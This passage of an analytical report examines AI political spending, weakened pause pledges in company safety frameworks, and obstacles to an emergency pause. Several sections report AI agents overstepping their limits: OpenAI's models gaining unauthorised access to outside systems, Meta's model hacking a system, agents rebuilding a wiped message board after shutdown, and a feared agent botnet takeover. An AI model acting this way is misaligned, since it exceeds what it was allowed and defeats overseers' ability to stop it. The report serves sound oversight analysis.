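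Anthropic employees gave their own money directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and five colleagues gave almost $2.2 million between them. These gifts would cover about 14% of what the network spent. The nonprofit also passed on at least $5.5 million from non-Anthropic donors it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. So voters could not find out who paid for much of the campaign for AI safeguards. Critics make the same complaint about Build American AI.

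Anthropic also created a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It can give directly to candidates, but only from voluntary employee contributions, which are capped at $5,000 a person each year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

### What the money achieved in the elections

The results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

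| Race | Spending by the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.2 million against Bores; Public First, $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
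| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

The fight over Bores was by far the most expensive. The side that wanted regulation spent 60% more than its opponents and still lost. Its spending is at odds with what Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not succeed in replacing Bores with an opponent of AI rules. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted a critic who noticed that the network did not celebrate the result.

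After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal election records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

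A super PAC network can have a high success rate without changing any result if it backs candidates who are already likely to win. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

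The losses are also hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same election. Without the AI industry's help, Graham might still have lost, possibly by more. Her opponent did use the issue against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

Some voters would not have known that AI was at stake. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, presented him as a "Trump conservative" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won the nomination. His victory may have given the industry an ally in Congress, but it doesn't show that Texans wanted weaker AI rules.

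### Has spending changed a law?

To show that money changed a law, researchers need evidence of what legislators would have done without it. The most direct evidence would be documents. The influence would be fairly clear if they showed that a legislator had no plans to make a change until a company's lobbyist sent an amendment, and then added the same words to a bill. Lobbying reports can't show this because they don't include the lobbyist's proposals or the legislator's reasons.

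Researchers could test the effect of this spending statistically by comparing how legislators who narrowly won with a network's support vote on an AI bill with how those who narrowly won despite its opposition vote on the same bill. They would have to allow for party and for what the legislators had said about AI before the money arrived, because committees choose candidates who already agree with them. The sample is very small, since only about a dozen competitive races had crypto or AI money in 2026, and the votes haven't happened yet because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

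No published study of this kind exists for an American AI law. Advocacy groups often cite spending alongside an outcome and infer that one caused the other. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $71 million in federal lobbying by eight technology companies in 2025 and blames the industry for blocking protections for children online. The companies spent the money and some of those protections failed, but bills fail for many reasons.

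The companies lost the clearest test of their influence so far. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The major AI companies favoured a federal standard over state rules, according to Bloomberg Government, but Congress dropped the measure at the last minute. President Trump later gave the companies part of what they wanted with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Lobbying may have contributed to the order, but Trump's advisers had also argued for it for their own reasons.

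Political spending can also scare legislators out of acting, which voting records wouldn't show. A legislator who saw $8.2 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill. To detect this, researchers would have to find bills that legislators planned and then abandoned, and ask why. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, is a counterexample. The White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, but he attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate seat. After the midterms, other legislators have less reason to be afraid. Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

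## Have companies kept their promises to pause?

Congress has passed no law designed to stop a dangerous AI model, so a pause still depends mainly on companies' own written promises about when they would stop. These promises are relevant to the claim that less safety-oriented companies make an emergency pause harder. A company that never pauses hasn't necessarily broken its promise, because it may have had its safeguards ready in time or rewritten the promise beforehand.

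### What companies promised

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI at a summit in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't reduce the risks enough.

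However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The commitments also allow a company to change its approach, as long as it tells the public why.

The Seoul commitments required signatories to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. Mistral and Zhipu still had not published one in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is the clearest breach of the commitments, and it leaves both companies without a published threshold at which they would stop.

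The five American developers did publish frameworks, and later changed most of them:

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities | February 2026: no automatic pause; any delay depends partly on Anthropic's position relative to competitors |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if safeguards can't bring its risk below Critical | April 2025: halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; requirements may loosen if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
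| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | 2026: a new framework with a weaker pledge, by the Future of Life Institute's assessment |
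| xAI | February 2025 (draft): temporarily shut down a system if running it makes a catastrophe materially more likely | mid-2026: no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, as the institute found |

In July 2026 the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

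These four companies have the highest safety scores of the nine in the index, and the other five had pledged little that they could weaken, so weakening a pledge doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. Meta's original clause applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it would stop applying once another company's model could give the same help.

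OpenAI's clause is narrower. The company may loosen its requirements only after confirming that the danger has changed and saying so publicly, and it must remain more careful than the rival. If a rival released a model that can help make a biological weapon, with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could release a similar model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would lower the standard for the rest.

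A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. If each badly guarded model has its own chance of escaping control, one company's carelessness is no less dangerous because a rival is careless too.

The wording of the frameworks also gives companies discretion over whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. They also found that some commitments had been weakened without a clear justification. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to give reasons, so an unexplained change breaks that promise even if the new wording is defensible.

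California's SB 53 may encourage developers to make vaguer promises. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A firm promise to pause is easier to break than a promise to consider pausing. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons.

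### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into levels of dangerous capability, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

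The clause never led to an announced pause. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The policy required these safeguards, and adding them let Anthropic keep its promise without pausing.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Under this version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

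Anthropic's main argument was that a developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, also reports that Anthropic said the industry had not agreed about risks as the company had hoped. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

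Models of a technology race give Anthropic's argument mixed support. A lab that slows down when others don't can raise the risk if only the winner's system is dangerous, but it can lower the risk if every lab adds to the danger. The argument is also weaker against short pauses, because a company with a lead can pause briefly and stay ahead.

Anthropic made the pledge in 2023 knowing that it had competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely therefore think it broke a commitment. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

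By late May, Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself in such a young field, but outsiders can't rely on a company's promise about what it will do in an emergency if it may change that promise a few weeks beforehand.

Companies have since replaced their unilateral promises with conditional ones. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that such a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. The companies didn't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who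 would decide.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems during a security test. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The halt had several parts, which OpenAI described in August and September:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research computers if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited version of this work fairly quickly.
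- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, on its latest models intended for release.
- From 7 August, it paused internal work with its next flagship, Astra, wherever that work did not meet new security rules.
- Until 28 August, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued throughout. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

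OpenAI's safety framework required a halt if a model reached the Critical level, but the training first stopped for a different reason. Altman said the security incident had forced OpenAI to pause, and the company's account dates the two-week pause from that incident. The framework did not promise a pause after such an incident. OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

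OpenAI mostly did what it had promised with Astra. It acted as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. But it let some Astra training continue under new security rules, which it wrote during the pause. It restarted the largest run four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level. This is consistent with the framework if the new safeguards were good enough, which outsiders could not check.

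The financial cost is also uncertain. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. That estimate doesn't include the cost of delaying its research, which was probably higher.

The most concrete result was a new procedure for stopping quickly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This promise is more precise than the older pause clauses because it sets a time limit and identifies who must act. But it applies to a single training run or test, so it would not stop the whole company.

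OpenAI also announced it would change its framework again, saying it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one. The new version could be stronger, since the old one had no rule for security incidents, but the change will also give OpenAI a chance to loosen the clause it had just had to apply.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents that summer. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model Meta was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. Neither company announced a halt to training, perhaps because their incidents were less serious than OpenAI's.

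### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down without a new incident. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several voluntary steps, of which three restrict Anthropic's most advanced models:

| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | pre-training of the next model, from November to at least January | smaller-scale research |
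| Waiting period | use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days after training | the same research with older models |
| Release pause | general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | sales of existing models |

The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the next model's alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

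Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would now use its chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, because it takes scarce specialists away from work on capabilities.

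Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or valued the company's reputation for safety more than six weeks of training.

The release pause had not yet hurt Anthropic much either. The company had released its newest models only three weeks earlier, and given its recent pace, customers would not have expected another upgrade until mid-January.

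### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

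The forecasters got this figure from a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the model, they delayed one pre-training run by six weeks and let the company's other research continue. Staff and existing AI models can still find better training methods during those six weeks, and the later run can use what they learned. The median comes from a wide range of outcomes, and Lifland thinks the computer model slightly underestimates the delay.

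The 14-day waiting period sounds less drastic, but the same group expects it to achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

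A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so its effects add up, whereas the training delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay isn't longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

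These estimates depend on a speculative model, and the forecasters who made it want a much longer slowdown. The estimates also measure only how much later dangerous systems would arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. Amodei's remark about competition could also be true, since a company may lose customers by releasing a product late even if its research barely slows.

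Anthropic has not committed to repeating any of this. It calls the waiting period an experiment, and Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the voluntary steps over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise is weaker than the 2023 one because it depends on a belief about AI in general, not on whether a particular model's safeguards are ready.

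Amodei also wants the government to be able to block "the training or deployment of models" that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the rule Anthropic abandoned in February but would apply to every American company, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument that it should not have to stop alone.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's fastest stop followed a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to that model or to the restricted Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to those working for Anthropic.

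Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order as an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for something that would not normally require one. The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but it had not used one to keep a widely available AI model from all foreigners worldwide.

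Anthropic complied within hours, according to Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. It disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. A company that doesn't know its users' nationality can't easily exclude only foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

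The government did not publish its reasons at the time. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards, which the company considered minor and common to other AI models. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling the company out. If they were, the order is poor evidence of how the government would respond to a similar danger at another company.

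The Commerce Department later allowed access for specific trusted partners. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The suspension showed that a company can withdraw a leading model worldwide on the day it decides to. Anthropic could do this because Fable 5 ran on servers it controlled. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training other models, so it had little to do with dangers that arise inside a company.

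### Withdrawing a product

Large technology firms and specialist labs have both withdrawn AI products quickly after public embarrassment:

| Product | Problem | Time until withdrawal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | users got it to post racist messages | less than a day | Microsoft abandoned it |
| Meta's Galactica, 2022 | it invented scientific facts and references | three days | the public demonstration did not return |
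| Google's Gemini images of people, 2024 | historically false pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | about three weeks | the feature began to return six months later |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, 2025 | excessive flattery of users | about four days | OpenAI restored the previous version |

Google acted within days once complaints about the images spread, and it kept the rest of Gemini running. OpenAI could replace the faulty update with a version customers already knew. Neither company had to give up much revenue, and the public could see what was wrong.

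These withdrawals show that large companies can stop quickly. They are weak evidence that companies would do so in an emergency involving catastrophic risk, because the signs of danger might appear only in a company's internal tests, and thousands of businesses might depend on the product.

### Promised and actual triggers

The safety frameworks describe an orderly sequence. A company tests a model, finds a dangerous capability and stops until its safeguards are adequate. Most of the stops in 2026 began in other ways:

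| Stop | What triggered it | Did a pause clause require it? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | government order | no | 18 days |
| OpenAI's training halt, July to August | security incident | no | two weeks for most of the affected training; until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August | possible Critical hacking ability | yes | from 7 August; some work was still paused on 18 August |
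| Anthropic's training delay, November | managers' decision to raise their standards | none cited | at least six weeks |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed the promised sequence, which suggests that a framework based solely on capability tests leaves out likely reasons for an emergency pause, such as an accident or a leak. The frameworks may still be useful, since OpenAI might have done less without a written rule.

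Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest safety scores, have announced halts to training, while Google, Meta and xAI have announced nothing comparable. This fits the claim that safety-focused companies are more willing to pause, but OpenAI also had the most serious known incident and was the only company to report that a model might have crossed its own threshold for halting development. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness, because no incident, order or published rule forced it to stop.

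All these stops were partial or short, and the companies kept selling other models. The Seoul commitments also cover a harder case, in which a company can't find adequate safeguards and has to go without a model until it finds them. OpenAI came closest to this when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was selling a replacement within weeks.

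## What would make an emergency pause harder at one company than at another?

Anthropic planned its November training delay and chose how long it would last, but in an emergency a company might have a few days to stop work it had expected to continue for months. Whether it could stop depends on who has the authority to order it, whether the company can afford it, whether the model can still be withdrawn, and what rivals do. If the common account is right, these factors should make stopping harder at less safety-oriented companies, and especially at large technology firms.

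### Who can order a stop

A written right to stop a model is of little use if nobody can exercise it in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop a system early enough to change the outcome. The paper treats a power to stop a system as unproven if nobody has ever used or tested it.

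| Developer | Who controls the company | Who could stop a model if the top executives refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 56.1% of the votes | nobody inside the company |
| xAI | Musk, with a majority of SpaceX's votes | nobody inside the company |
| Anthropic | seven co-founders, with 50.1% of most votes; a trust elects most of the board | the board, if the trust's directors act |
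| OpenAI | a nonprofit foundation that appoints the board | a safety committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders held just over half of the votes at the end of 2024 | unclear to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers |

Zuckerberg's votes let him choose Meta's directors, so the board can't restrain him for long. Meta could be the easiest of these companies to stop, because he needs nobody's consent, but it would be one of the hardest if he disagreed that there was an emergency. Musk is in the same position at SpaceX.

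Anthropic's trust is supposed to prevent this kind of dependence on one person's judgement. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. They can also remove directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

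But the trustees can't order engineers to halt a training run. They would have to learn of the danger and persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That could take longer than the emergency allows. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. For now, a quick pause at Anthropic depends on its founders, much as one at Meta depends on Zuckerberg.

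OpenAI's internal safety group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The board's safety committee is above those leaders and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under conditions that Delaware's attorney general set in October 2025. On paper, that is the clearest power in the table to stop a release against the executives' wishes.

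A board may struggle to enforce a pause that its staff oppose. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about pausing a model, but a board that ordered a pause would face the same risk. Staff could also press executives to pause. At a company whose researchers worry about catastrophe, executives who ignored a warning might lose people they need.

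Outsiders can't tell who at Google DeepMind would decide on an emergency pause. An unclear chain of command could delay a pause by days while executives at the lab and its parent company work out whose decision it is. The reviewers could judge only what Google had disclosed, so the company may have settled this internally.

People with the authority to pause also need to hear about the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI has the second-highest safety score of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, so a good score does not guarantee that the people in charge will hear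 warnings and take them seriously.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is a step toward such a rule. In a fast emergency, a rule like this matters more than who elects the directors.

Who has the formal authority to order a pause doesn't depend on a company's safety orientation or size. Founders control Anthropic, which scores highest on safety, as well as Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet. OpenAI is different because it began as a nonprofit. Safety orientation has more effect on how leaders use their authority and whether staff dare to interrupt them.

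### Can the company afford to stop?

A large firm might be able to pause more easily than a specialist lab, mainly because it has other income. At SpaceX, for example, AI brought in only about 17% of revenue in 2025.

The difference between companies matters less if only training stops, because a lab can keep selling its existing models. Amodei told a conference in September that even if AI stopped improving, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If he is right, a lab could keep growing during a pause in training. But rivals that kept improving their models could take its customers.

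Stopping sales would be much more expensive, because a lab would have to keep paying its largest bills. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that the agreements Anthropic made in the eleven months to August 2026 are worth up to $517 billion. Anthropic's cash, about $212 billion including the money from its stock market listing, covers roughly a quarter of the $800 billion.

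How long the money would last depends on when the bills fall due. If Anthropic had to pay the $800 billion in equal instalments over ten years, it could make the payments for about two years and eight months without selling anything. If the instalments were spread over five years, it could make them for about 16 months. These figures leave out salaries and other costs, and a company would run into trouble with lenders and suppliers well before it ran out of cash. Still, Anthropic could afford to stop for a few weeks, so lack of cash would be a weak reason not to pause in a short emergency.

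Large firms can also put their data centres to other uses during a pause. Meta can use its chips to choose posts and advertisements, while Google and Microsoft can rent out computing power. A lab that rents its chips from another company may have to keep paying for them while they sit idle. According to ABC News, Zuckerberg says companies should commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. If Meta does this, a halt to training would idle only a minority of its chips.

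The companies also depend on one another for money. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay, that would hurt SpaceX, the parent company of one of Anthropic's rivals. Large investors and suppliers may therefore press a specialist lab to resume work even if its managers would prefer to wait.

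### Would shareholders allow it?

Shareholders have little power to prevent a pause where founders hold most of the votes, as at Meta and SpaceX. The usual reply to the argument from diversification, that shareholders wouldn't let a large listed company stop even if it could afford to, applies better to Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. Shareholders can also sue, but American courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith. Anthropic's directors have extra protection because it is a public benefit corporation.

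Shareholders can still put pressure on a company by selling. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and cuts the pay of employees who receive shares. This could hurt a specialist lab that depends on scarce researchers more than it would hurt Meta.

Anthropic accepted that pressure when it listed its shares in November 2026. Two months earlier, Karpf had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay the listing. Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and that the industry shouldn't be left to restrain itself.

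Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A private company has no public share price to fall when it postpones a model. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at about the same time, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu). Those investors also expect a return, and a company that needs new money may have to heed its investors more than a listed company with plenty of cash does.

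So far, investors have tolerated a short training delay at one company. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 listing price in the week before it announced the delay, but rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). By contrast, global markets fell on the Monday after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace for the industry (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). One day's prices prove little, but the difference is what one would expect if investors feared an industry-wide slowdown more than a six-week delay at one lab.

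The financial obstacles to a pause depend mainly on a company's cash, contracts and other businesses. By these measures, a large technology firm can pause more easily than a specialist lab, contrary to the common account. But a company that can afford a pause may not be willing to have one. Meta is among the companies that could best afford it, and Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown.

### Can the company take the model back?

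If a company has published a model's weights, an emergency pause can only prevent the next release. The company could delete its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies and revoke the licence. Law-abiding businesses might then stop using the model, but a criminal group with a copy wouldn't.

Meta could not recall the weights of its LLaMA model after they leaked in 2023. It was giving them only to approved researchers. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. It published the weights of later versions deliberately.

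A partial recall may still be worthwhile for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most users would have to rent them. If the big cloud companies refused to run a dangerous model, they would cut off many of its users. They couldn't stop a government or a well-funded group with its own chips, or people using smaller models trained on the dangerous model's answers.

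Refusing to run an open model would also be unpopular with American companies. Many use Chinese open models because these are cheaper and easier to customise, and make the companies less dependent on the frontier labs. Olson suggests that restrictions could cause "many U.S. businesses to revolt".

Large technology firms such as Alibaba publish weights, and so do specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral. Even OpenAI has published an open-weight model. Anthropic, by contrast, didn't sign a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, although it said it had never advocated a ban, according to Willison (2026).

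Four of the five lowest scorers in the AI Safety Index publish the weights of leading models, so this obstacle to a pause tends to be larger at companies with low safety scores. The reason may be commercial rather than low concern about safety, since companies behind the frontier can use free models to attract users who would otherwise choose a better closed one.

Closed models can be hard to withdraw too, once many products depend on them. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, email and phones, and Microsoft has put AI assistants into its office software. A company can sometimes return to an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or switch off the AI features and leave the rest of the product running. That doesn't work if the older model has the same fault, or if customers have replaced staff and software with the new model.

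Anthropic could disable Claude Fable 5 within hours partly because the model had been on sale for only three days. After a year, hospitals, banks and software companies might rely on it, and withdrawing it suddenly could cause harm. This obstacle grows as a model gets older and more widely used, so it is likely to be large at Google and Microsoft, and at any specialist lab that sells successfully to businesses.

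A lab may also depend on its own models, which would make a pause harder. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, according to Axios. If Anthropic suspected that its best model was inserting faults into that code, it would have to investigate without the tool that does most of its programming. Few companies have automated as much of their own research as the frontier labs, so this dependence is a bigger obstacle at those labs, where halting internal use might matter most.

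A pause is also harder when agents are already working on a task. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service its rogue agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of OpenAI restarting its evaluations. An order to stop is therefore only useful if staff can find every place where the agents are running.

### Who supports a coordinated slowdown?

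A company may also refuse to stop because it expects its rivals to continue. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

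The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than slowing down immediately. OpenAI endorsed it and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some Meta employees also signed, although their chief executive later rejected a coordinated slowdown, so it is a simplification to assign each company a single safety orientation.

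On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slowdown to begin. AI was increasingly building better AI, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed three steps:

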